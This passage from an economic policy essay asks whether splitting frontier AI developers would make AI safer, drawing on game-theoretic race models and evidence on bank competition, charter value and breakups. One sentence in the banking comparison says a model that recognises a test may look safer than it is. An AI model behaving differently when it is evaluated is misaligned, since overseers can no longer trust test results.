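| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
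| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These probabilities describe a hypothetical scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 75 percent for three labs and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ so that three racing labs would behave as in that example, which means that only the changes from 75 percent come from the model.

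The results depend heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If Gan assumes 25 percent, a rule that limited every lab's pace would remove 21 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 points in the main scenario. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are only 5 to 10 percent. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the hazard externality would already push the labs past it.

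Whether more labs race harder also depends on how the hazard is divided. In the table, the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are, so each new lab makes the others less dangerous. Gan also tries fixing the hazard per lab, which seems closer to a horizontal split, since each successor would train its own models and could cause an accident by itself. Every lab then counts a third of its own hazard whether it has one rival or four. The hurdle is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four, so a fourth lab would make each of the others slightly more willing to wait. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because a catastrophe could start in more places.

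Each new lab in Gan's model also has a full set of chips, whereas a breakup would divide one company's existing chips and so slow its successors down. In Gan's equations, though, halving the computing power spent on research delays the end of the takeoff period by only about four months, from 18 months to 22.1. If competition then pushed each of two successors to raise research's share of its computing power from 50 to 95 percent, as in the four-lab case, each would use almost as much for research as the undivided company did.

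Consolidation appears to reduce risk much less than a direct limit on speed. Going from three labs to two lowers the modelled risk from 75 to 53 percent. Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers it only to 53.6 percent, because the labs respond to the added safety by racing harder. A rule setting the same research share for all three labs would lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent. The White House Accord of September 2026 contains no limit on speed, so it would leave the hurdle unchanged.

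In Gan's model, the incentive to race also disappears if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full effect of its research on the shared hazard. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule even if their number stayed the same. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they did publish. Still, a court might reduce racing more by making developers share research, as Google must now share search data, than by splitting one of them up.

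### Whether rivals can hold back without an agreement

In some models, competitors have almost no incentive to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing for a decisive advantage. It argues that if a disaster would hit both sides whoever caused it, the risk gives neither side a reason to let the other go first, so it cancels out of the decision. A model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, similarly suggests that incentives will favour speed until the racers have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the danger. But the risk cancels out completely only if one racer's restraint wouldn't make catastrophe any less likely. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down does reduce the total hazard, and it takes part of that benefit into account when choosing its speed.

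*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when two firms that care only about profit can slow down without a contract. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that current safety knowledge can handle. If it goes above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

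Whether the firms race depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Below the lower cutoff, the firms race. Above the upper cutoff, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between the two, both racing and restraint are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

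In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both held back. But a leader that holds back while its rival races earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too, so it races. Faster progress in safety research, a higher hazard and more patient owners all make restraint easier to sustain.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that shows restraint has to let its rival catch up before the two advance together. If one developer were split into two equal successors, they would start level and could skip that step. An even split is therefore the most favourable starting point in this model, whereas it was the worst in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continuously and can respond, while the teams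 in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once and take more risk when they know more about each other.

This result weakens when firms hide their progress. A firm that can develop a model in secret for months can build a large lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate hazard levels, firms stay restrained only if this delay is below some maximum. A breakup order that required both successors to disclose their internal capabilities promptly could therefore help. Watching a rival and matching its pace also carries less antitrust risk than signing an agreement with it. But the result assumes only two firms, and a split of OpenAI, for example, would leave at least six major American developers watching one another.

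Having more developers may also change how rivals respond when one slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect the others to slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, when N labs are evenly matched, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where Π is the prize. That threshold is zero for two labs, three for three and eight for four. If the prize is 3B, a single rival would slow down too, two rivals wouldn't react, and three would want to speed up.

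In Gan's model, even a drastic slowdown by one of three labs reduces the risk fairly little. If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. A breakup that created one unusually careful company would probably have a similarly limited effect on the others.

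### What people did in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited players online and paired them, with each player running a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more within the round. When the players' choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6.

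Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize. Winners and tied players then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The analysis covered 338 players in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

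The results supported neither of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured before the race, didn't predict their choices.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. Among tied players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with roughly 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out what players had done in the first round. Among players who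 had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of being ahead was to slightly raise the odds of choosing Unsafe.

These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han say that they don't establish cause and effect. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so companies that share a catastrophic risk might take more chances than these players did. On the other hand, unlike the anonymous online players, companies have boards, safety staff and reputations to protect.

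Every race in the experiment had two players, so it can't show the effect of adding competitors. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same kind of race with AI language models as players, in groups of two to five. Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave. The claim that more competitors means less care therefore still depends almost entirely on theory.

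If falling behind makes companies reckless, a breakup could reduce safety even without adding a strong new rival. A successor with half the original company's staff and chips would start behind every developer that the government hadn't broken up.

### What vertical separation would change

Most of these models are about the number of labs, so they apply most directly to horizontal splits. A vertical separation, such as moving DeepMind out of Alphabet, might leave the number unchanged but reduce the money and computing power behind one lab. In *Racing to the Precipice*, this makes the industry safer if the lab is the runner-up, because the lead widens, and more dangerous if it is the leader, because the lead narrows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result about resources is also relevant, although it concerns firms' resources in general rather than a cut to one firm's.

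Separation also changes who pays for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safe, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses then decide whether to add their own safety training before competing for customers. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation.

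The competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. As a hypothetical example, suppose $10 million of safety training at DeepMind would save Google's products $15 million in accidents. Alphabet owns both, so it would gain $5 million by paying for the training. If DeepMind were independent and could recover only half of the savings through its fees, it would receive $7.5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it wouldn't do the training.

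A minimum safety standard would correct this, although Tsoy finds that a strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The model suggests that separation might weaken the incentive to fix a chatbot's everyday errors. It explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether separation would make a developer more or less likely to lose control of an AI system.

### The case for competition

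Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026) that competition would make AI safer because, if two labs offer equally capable models, many customers will choose the one they consider safer. Large companies are especially likely to do this, since an AI accident could cost them a lot of money. Frazier suggests that this is why some have been slower to adopt xAI's Grok than comparable versions of ChatGPT. For this to work, customers need good information about risks and several models to choose from.

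Tsoy's model partly supports him, since competition increases spending on safety among businesses that bear the cost of accidents. The argument is much weaker for harm to other people. A bank may avoid a chatbot that misleads its customers, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a biological weapon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the precedent of social media, where healthy competition didn't stop the spread of recommendation algorithms that promote addictive content and harm society. Users kept choosing products with those algorithms, so rival companies had a strong incentive to copy them.

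Competition can also prevent a single point of failure. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one developer's model, a hidden flaw in it could disrupt them all at once. If two suppliers each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, both would fail in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. Two companies formed by splitting one developer would be less independent, because they would start with copies of the same flawed models. More importantly, a second supplier helps only if the first one fails harmlessly. One escaped or stolen model may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a second developer adds another chance of that happening.

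The political argument for competition is that large companies are hard to regulate. Frazier warns that a small group of dominant companies can capture their regulators, and that governments hesitate to impose rules that might drive an essential supplier out of business. This seems right, and is a good reason to worry about developers that the government cannot let fail. But splitting these developers might not make them small enough to solve this problem. Half of OpenAI, at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, would still be worth over $600 billion. A split would also give the regulator another company to inspect, and a common limit on the speed of development would need one more company to comply.

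Frazier concedes that having many labs at the frontier may make the worst outcomes more likely, such as loss of control or theft of model weights. He accepts this risk because he considers the harm from concentration certain. His main example is Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph business in the nineteenth century and charged 38 cents for ten words when twenty words cost 25 cents in England. But the country could recover from expensive telegrams, which might not be true of a catastrophe. A certain but moderate loss can be better than a small chance of an enormous one. Frontier AI also doesn't look much like Western Union's monopoly so far, because the lead keeps changing hands.

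Frazier wants governments to release more data, fund shared research on reliability and alignment, and give researchers and start-ups access to public computing power. He doesn't propose breaking up a developer. Some of his proposals would help smaller companies without creating another frontier lab, so they are safer ways to get the benefits of competition than a horizontal split.

### Whether an independent DeepMind would race less

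People who worry about AI risk have made opposite predictions about separating DeepMind from Google. Those in favour expect DeepMind to slow down because it would have less money and computing power, and no parent company pressing it for products. They also think AI labs take the dangers more seriously than large technology companies do, so DeepMind and OpenAI could coordinate more easily than Google and Microsoft.

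Opponents reply that an independent DeepMind would have to fund itself. Inside Google, it can rely on advertising revenue and help the company by gradually improving search and phones. On its own, it might turn to riskier work, such as military contracts, or take funding from another technology company that would press it for products. Opponents also expect Google to start a rival lab. After a breakup that destroyed billions of dollars in value, executives might be afraid even to meet their rivals to discuss slowing down.

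Gan's formula helps to locate the disagreement. It gives every lab the same B, but it can be applied to a single lab if all three have an equal chance of winning. If Alphabet's other businesses, such as advertising, are worth ten times Gan's B and would survive a defeat in the AI race, its hurdle for accepting a month's delay is only about 2.1 percent, because it has much to lose from a catastrophe and relatively little to gain from winning. An independent DeepMind with a quarter of Gan's B would have a hurdle of about 12.8 percent. On these invented figures, the other businesses make Alphabet far more patient than a separate DeepMind would be.

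The comparison reverses if Google would lose its search business to whichever company had the best AI, because those ten units would then be part of the prize. Google's hurdle would rise to about 15.8 percent, and DeepMind would have good reason to want to escape its parent's pressure. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain only a few months after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that it does see AI as a threat to search. It no longer looks like a complacent monopoly that lets its researchers take their time.

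Independence wouldn't relieve DeepMind of much commercial pressure. Anthropic is independent, but it must grow very quickly to pay for its computing commitments. DeepMind would probably need similar contracts, perhaps with Google itself. A spin-off could plausibly slow DeepMind down if the breakup order barred Alphabet from training frontier models and gave DeepMind enough money to operate for years without a major new product. If Alphabet could still train frontier models, the most likely result would be one more frontier developer, and both companies would have more reason to hurry.

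## Whether competition made banks safer or riskier

Banking provides real-world evidence on whether competition makes companies less careful, which the AI race models do not. Governments have repeatedly changed how hard banks compete, and banks fail often enough for economists to count the failures. A failed bank also harms people who had no say in its decisions, as a careless AI developer might. Economists still disagree about whether competition makes banks safer or riskier, and their two main theories predict opposite results.

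### How competition can make a bank gamble

*Charter value* is the future profit a bank loses if it fails, which gives it a reason to be careful. Much of this value comes from limited competition, because a bank with few rivals can pay savers little interest and lend their money at a much higher rate. *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco Economic Letter, reports one estimate that cheap deposits alone were worth about $1.7 trillion to American banks in 2023.

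In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) used charter value to explain why federal deposit insurance, which repays savers when a bank fails, worked well for most of its first fifty years but ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. The insurance had always encouraged banks to take risks, because they paid the same premium however risky their loans were. Keeley argued that banks had avoided those risks while they had too much to lose. When competition reduced their charter values, they bought riskier assets and held less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before anyone else has to pay.

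Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank can choose between two loan books. The safe book earns its owners $10 million this year for certain. The risky book has an 80 percent chance of earning them $30 million and a 20 percent chance of bankrupting the bank, so it earns them $24 million on average. The owners of a bankrupt bank get nothing, but they owe nothing, because the insurer pays the depositors. If the bank survives, its owners also keep its future profits.

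| Future profits if the bank survives | Value of the safe book to the owners | Value of the risky book to the owners | Owners' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 + 100 = $110 million | 24 + 0.8 × 100 = $104 million | Safe |
| $40 million | 10 + 40 = $50 million | 24 + 0.8 × 40 = $56 million | Risky |

The owners switch to the risky book when future profits fall below $70 million, because a 20 percent chance of losing $70 million cancels the extra $14 million it brings in. The gamble is bad for society in both rows. If a failure costs the insurer $150 million, the risky book loses $6 million on average (24 − 0.2 × 150), before counting the lost future profits.

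*Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988), the working paper behind Keeley's article, used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Companies that investors valued highly relative to their assets held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, whose owners would have demanded higher rates from a bank that looked likely to fail. But a high valuation doesn't always reflect safety, because in a boom investors will also pay a lot for a bank that is growing quickly by making risky loans.

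Bad policy added to the effects of competition. Congress and regulators loosened their control of banks in the 1980s without reforming deposit insurance, as the Minneapolis Fed's *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance* pointed out. The results were worst at the savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly made home loans. By March 1989 their insurance fund was insolvent by about $90 billion, according to the FRBSF Weekly Letter's *The Thrift Insurance Crisis* (1989). A sharp rise in interest rates from late 1979 through 1981, not competition, set off the crisis. Still, the thrifts it made insolvent had little charter value left, so their owners could gain from a gamble and had almost nothing to lose.

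### How market power can make borrowers gamble

In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) argued that the older theory had left out the borrowers. A bank with few rivals can charge more for loans. A business that owes more interest keeps less of the profit from a modest success, so it has more reason to try something risky. If the business fails, the bank bears the loss. Market power can therefore give a bank a riskier set of loans even if the bank does not seek more risk. In an earlier version, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, De Nicolo and Boyd (2003) complained that the older theory had encouraged regulators to respond to instability by letting banks merge.

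The two theories use almost the same mathematics. In each, someone invests borrowed money in a project that returns S with probability p(S) and otherwise returns nothing. More ambitious projects have a higher S and a lower p(S). If the investor has to repay R after a success and nothing after a failure, the expected profit is

p(S) × (S − R).

Raising R reduces the investor's reward for success but doesn't make failure worse, so the investor chooses a higher S and accepts more risk. In the charter value theory, the investor is the bank and R is what it owes its depositors, which rises when banks compete for deposits. In Boyd and de Nicoló's theory, the investor is the bank's customer and R is the loan repayment, which falls when lenders compete.

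Suppose a shop owner borrows $100,000 for a year. A safe plan has a 98 percent chance of returning $145,000, and a risky plan has an 88 percent chance of returning $149,000. Either plan returns nothing if it fails. At 6 percent interest, the owner's average profit is $38,220 from the safe plan and $37,840 from the risky one. At 12 percent, the averages are $32,340 and $32,560, so the owner chooses the risky plan and the chance of default rises from 2 to 12 percent.

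### Why the relation may be U-shaped

Martinez-Miera and Repullo combined the two effects in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010). In Boyd and de Nicoló's model, a bank's loans all succeed or fail together. In reality, some borrowers default while others repay, and the interest from those who repay helps cover the losses. Competition lowers loan rates, which makes borrowers more careful but also reduces the interest available to cover losses.

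To see both effects, suppose many shop owners like the one above borrow from the same bank, which pays its depositors 3 percent and has no capital of its own.

| Loan rate | Borrowers' choice | Average share of loans that default | Share of defaults the bank can absorb | Danger of bank failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (little competition) | Risky | 12% | 8.0% | High |
| 6% (some competition) | Safe | 2% | 2.8% | Lower |
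| 4% (intense competition) | Safe | 2% | 1.0% | High |

In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, the danger typically follows a U-shaped curve, first falling and then rising as competition increases. When there are very many banks, the thinner cushion always matters more. Mergers could therefore make banks safer in a crowded market but riskier when only a few are left.

A bank can also become more careful and more likely to fail at the same time. In the model from *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, banks with shrinking profit margins respond to the greater threat of failure by making safer loans. But the lost income outweighs the extra caution, so competition makes the banks less stable. Similarly, the companies formed by breaking up an AI developer might each devote more of their attention to safety than the original company did, yet be less able to afford a security team or withstand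 a long delay.

### What happened when competition increased

These theories are hard to test by counting banks. A booming town attracts more banks and more lending, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. According to Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the ideal experiment would randomly vary the barriers to new banks across otherwise identical towns.

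In *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) studied a natural experiment from the National Banking Era, which followed the American Civil War. Opening a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people required twice as much capital as in a smaller town. Towns just below and just above this cutoff were otherwise similar, but entry was cheaper in the smaller ones. Where entry was cheaper, banks lent more and the local economy grew more, but the banks also took more risk and were more likely to default.

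The result has held up fairly well. In *A comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"* (2024), Calef, Chzhen and colleagues reproduced the original estimates apart from one minor discrepancy. They found mostly similar results when they changed the method, although the choice of towns and control variables made some difference.

This evidence is especially useful for AI because competition made these banks riskier even though their depositors had reason to watch them and their owners had more to lose than modern shareholders do. The United States had no federal deposit insurance at the time, and shareholders in a failed national bank could lose their investment and then owe up to the same amount again.

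Evidence from the late twentieth century supports the same conclusion. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, found that stronger competition "materially boosts" banks' risk-taking. It lowered their profits and charter values and led them to offer riskier services outside traditional banking. Their related paper *Competition and Bank Liquidity Creation* describes a way to measure the competitive pressure on each bank as American states opened their borders to banks from other states at different times in the 1980s and 1990s. Banks closer to a newly admitted group of rivals faced more pressure, so the amount of competition could differ between banks in the same state.

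Opening a state's borders gives its banks new places to lend as well as new rivals, and either could change their risk-taking. Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen (2019), in *Deregulation, Market Structure, and the Demise of Old-School Banking*, separated the two effects. Competition by itself raised the cost of deposits and cut profit margins, and banks responded by taking more risk, as the charter value theory predicts. They also became more likely to sell themselves to other banks, so some of the competition didn't last.

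Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2005), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, found the opposite in two large samples, one of about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and the other of banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. They scored how far each bank was from failure using its average return, its capital and how much its returns varied. For example, a bank that earns an average of 1 percent on its assets, holds capital worth 9 percent of them and has returns with a standard deviation of 2 percent scores (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Its returns would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital.

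In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets earned higher profits but were closer to failure. This counts against the charter value theory, which predicts that higher profits make banks more careful. But the comparison shows only a correlation between concentration and risk. A poor region with a volatile economy may attract few banks and also make them riskier. Carlson and colleagues' comparison of similar towns is better evidence of cause and effect, though it covers a narrower range of banks.

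Competition can also strengthen a banking system by removing its weakest members. In *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, Carlson and Mitchener studied national banks in the 1920s and 1930s. Banks that could open branches competed harder with local banks and forced the weak ones out, which left a stronger system even if the branch banks were no safer. This selection works when weak companies leave before they do much damage. Customers might abandon a careless AI developer after a series of small accidents, but the developer could cause a catastrophe before they do.

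Zigraiova and Havranek (2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the average effect of competition on bank stability was close to zero. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2020), in *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*, confirmed this main result, including with 35 studies that the original had left out, but found some of the original's other findings less reliable.

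Competition can matter even if its average effect is near zero. If the true relation is U-shaped, findings from crowded and concentrated markets will tend to cancel out. The effect also varies by country. Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2013), in *Bank Competition and Stability*, found that competition increased banks' fragility more in countries with more generous deposit insurance, tighter legal limits on banks' activities, better-developed stock markets, and more sharing of borrower information among lenders. Limits on activities may leave banks with fewer ways to replace lost profits, and shared information may make it easier for rivals to take each other's best customers.

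The better-designed American studies therefore support the charter value theory, but they don't show that it holds in general. They make it plausible that splitting an AI developer horizontally would give the resulting companies less reason to be careful. The more closely AI developers resemble the banks in these studies, the more plausible this is.

### Banks that are too big to fail

Large banks have another reason to be careless, whatever the level of competition. If a bank's collapse would damage the whole economy, the government may rescue it. Lenders who expect a rescue don't charge the bank more when it takes risks, so it can borrow cheaply to fund them. This is the *too big to fail* problem. In 1984, after the government rescued Continental Illinois, then one of the largest American banks, the chief regulator of national banks told Congress that it would not let the eleven largest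 fail.

An expected rescue can also cancel the effect of charter value. In the earlier example, a bank with $100 million of future profits chose the safe book. Suppose its owners think there is a 50 percent chance that the government would rescue them too and let them keep those profits. The risky book is then worth 24 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = $114 million to them, against $110 million for the safe one, so they gamble. They would choose the safe book only if future profits exceeded $140 million, compared with $70 million when they expect no rescue.

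Governments often protect a bank's creditors but not its shareholders. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the authorities protected even deposits above the insurance limit, while the shareholders lost their investment. According to the FRBSF Economic Letter, the bank was only the 16th largest in the country. Size alone doesn't decide who gets help, so breaking a giant bank into several medium-sized ones would not necessarily end the expectation of a rescue. If those banks held similar investments, they could all fail in the same month, and a government might find that as hard to ignore as the failure of one giant bank.

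The same applies to a frontier developer that hospitals, banks and the armed forces depend on. If its managers expect a rescue, splitting the company could make them more careful, but only if one successor could replace the other when it failed. Flaws the successors share might prevent that. With or without a split, a government could reduce the need for a rescue more directly by requiring important customers to keep a second supplier ready.

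### Which conditions also hold for AI

Boyd and de Nicoló's theory has no obvious counterpart for competition between developers, because developers sell a service and don't lend money. It may apply better to competition between their suppliers. A developer that owes a cloud company billions of dollars resembles the shop owner with an expensive loan. If only a spectacular success would pay the bill, the developer has more reason to release a model before it has finished testing it. On this reasoning, competition between chip and cloud suppliers could make developers safer, even if competition between developers didn't. Vertical separation would help only if it lowered the price of computing, and it might not, because giving a cloud business a new owner doesn't add a supplier.

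The charter value theory carries over more directly, but it relies on several features of banking that AI may lack.

Frontier developers have no equivalent of deposit insurance. Their lenders and shareholders would lose money in a collapse, so they have some reason to ask about risks. Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens's results suggest that competition would therefore do less harm in AI than in a heavily insured banking system, though it could still do some, as it did in the National Banking Era. But investors have a reason to worry only about risks to their own money. They can penalize a developer for carelessness that might bankrupt it, but they gain nothing by penalizing it for harm to other people that it will never have to pay for.

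Shareholders in AI developers, like those in modern banks, have limited liability. They can lose only what they invested, even if a developer's model causes damage worth many times the company's value. The owners of nineteenth-century national banks could lose more than their investment, so the harm from competition could be larger in AI than Carlson and colleagues found. Owners would have an extra reason to be careful if a disaster could hurt them personally, but this applies only to the most extreme risks.

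Economists can count failed banks and estimate how close the others are to failing. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Test results may also make a developer look safer than it is if its model can recognise a test. This lack of data doesn't show whether competition is better or worse for AI safety, but it makes carelessness harder to punish, because an investor can't see a developer's charter value at risk as a large depositor can see a bank's bad loans.

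Competition made banks easier to judge. In *Competition and Bank Opacity*, Jiang and colleagues found that banks facing more competition corrected their published accounts less often and made fewer unexplained adjustments to the money they set aside for bad loans. But banks already had to publish audited accounts under common rules. AI developers have no comparable rules for reporting dangerous abilities, and more competition would also give them more reason to keep test results secret.

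**Capital rules.** Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which can replace lost charter value. In the earlier example, the bank with $40 million of future profits would choose the safe book if its owners also had $40 million of capital to lose, because the total would exceed $70 million. No such rule applies to frontier developers, but they have raised huge sums from shareholders, while a typical bank funds about nine-tenths of its assets with debt. That should make developers' owners more careful than a bank's for now, though the difference will shrink if developers borrow heavily to pay for data centres. Even a large capital requirement would deter only accidents that could bankrupt the company.

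Bank examiners can read a bank's loan files, order it to raise capital and close it. Most outside evaluators of AI models work by invitation and can't stop a release. Competition could therefore do more damage in AI than in banking, because nobody has the power to catch a developer that responds by cutting its testing. Access alone isn't enough, though, since examiners were supervising Silicon Valley Bank when it failed.

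Banks and AI developers can both cause losses that fall on outsiders, but these losses could be much larger in AI. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that destroys the company and kills a million people. The average loss to its shareholders is $20 billion. At $10 million per life, the average loss to the victims is $100 billion, which the shareholders can ignore unless the law makes them pay. Even an enormous charter value would therefore produce too little caution. Breaking up the company would reduce the shareholders' potential loss, but a model owned by one of the parts might be just as dangerous.

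**A prize for arriving first.** The most important difference is that a developer that slows down may lose its future profits to a faster rival, while a bank that turns down risky loans can usually expect to be in business next year and so keeps its charter value. Suppose a developer faces the same choice as the bank in the earlier example, but has only a 60 percent chance of keeping its market if it is careful. With $40 million of future profits at stake, care is worth 10 + 0.6 × 40 = $34 million and speed is worth 24 + 0.8 × 40 = $56 million. With $100 million at stake, care is worth $70 million and speed is worth $104 million. The advantage of speed therefore grows from $22 million to $34 million as future profits increase, which is the reverse of what happens at the bank.

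High expected profits may therefore make a frontier developer more reckless, even though they would make a bank more careful. Limiting the number of developers, as governments once limited the number of banks, would protect safety only if a developer that slowed down could expect to keep its customers.

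## What happened to safety when banks, power plants, railways and aircraft makers were split

A breakup divides staff, equipment and responsibilities that one organisation used to hold together, which can affect safety even if the number of competitors stays the same. Over the past century, governments and companies have split banks, electricity companies, railways and an aircraft maker. In most cases they wanted better or cheaper services and only hoped that safety would not suffer.

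Researchers have seldom studied how such splits affected safety. In the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), Andrew Evans, a professor of transport risk at Imperial College London, describes a review by Egan and colleagues of how privatisation affected health and safety in any industry. Of 13,532 possibly relevant studies, only 11 met their standards. These gave no robust evidence that injuries to workers or customers increased. The strongest of the 11 did find more stress-related illness among employees after a privatisation that came with job cuts, which is a bad sign for a small safety team during a breakup.

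### Banks

Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act in 1933, after thousands of banks failed. It barred commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from underwriting securities. An underwriter helps a company sell bonds or shares to the public and vouches for their quality. Supporters of the act saw a conflict of interest in doing both. Suppose a bank has lent $5 million to a steel company that is running out of money. The bank could sell $5 million of the company's bonds to its trusting customers and have the company use the proceeds to repay the loan. If the company then collapsed, the customers would bear the loss instead of the bank.

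If banks had often done this, the securities they underwrote would have performed worse than those underwritten by investment banks, which had no such loans to recover. Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, found no evidence of worse performance. Investors seem to have known about the conflict of interest and allowed for it, so a bank that wanted a good price had to offer sound securities.

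That result concerns cheating and doesn't show whether underwriting made banks more likely to fail. Bank failures became much rarer after the separation, but the same law created federal deposit insurance, which stopped the panics in which savers rushed to withdraw their money. Later history therefore can't easily settle the question, and separation may have contributed little to the decline.

Banks could also manage the conflict without a split. Before 1933, some underwrote securities in an internal department, while others used an affiliate, a company in the same group with its own capital and board. Kroszner and Rajan (1997), in *Organization structure and credibility*, found that the departments seem to have handled better companies and securities, yet the affiliates sold theirs at higher prices. They attribute this to investors trusting underwriters more when they worked at a distance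 from the bank's loan officers. Banks moved strongly towards affiliates during the 1920s, apparently not because of regulation. Kroszner and Rajan concluded that regulators might reasonably want such "firewalls", but that market pressure might lead banks to build them anyway.

A frontier developer could likewise place the team that decides whether a model is safe to release in a department under the chief executive, a subsidiary with its own board, or an independent company. The banking evidence suggests that a subsidiary can win outsiders' trust without a change of owner. It also suggests that trust is a poor guide to quality, since the less trusted departments appear to have chosen the better securities. The pressure on banks came from investors who would lose their own money, whereas most potential victims of an AI catastrophe aren't the developer's customers.

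*Securities Activities in Banking Conglomerates* (1997), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, also favoured letting banks choose where to put their securities units. It argued that governments should correct the distortions caused by their protection of banks rather than make that choice for them.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain chose something between internal reform and a split. Under rules that took effect in January 2019, a banking group with more than £25 billion of deposits from households and small businesses had to keep them in a separate *ring-fenced* bank with its own board. That bank can make ordinary loans but can't trade securities for profit. The group may still own an investment bank, but can't fund it with the protected deposits. The rules were meant to let the investment bank fail without endangering savings and everyday payments.

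Chavaz and Elliott (2020) studied ring-fencing for the Bank of England in *Separating Retail and Investment Banking*. No ring-fenced bank had failed by then, so they examined lending rather than failures. Banking groups that could no longer use household deposits for investment banking put more of them into domestic mortgages. Smaller lenders then faced stronger competition and took more risk. Breaking up an AI developer could similarly increase risk at other companies. If an order separated DeepMind from Alphabet and barred Alphabet from training frontier models, Alphabet might rent its spare chips to a less careful developer.

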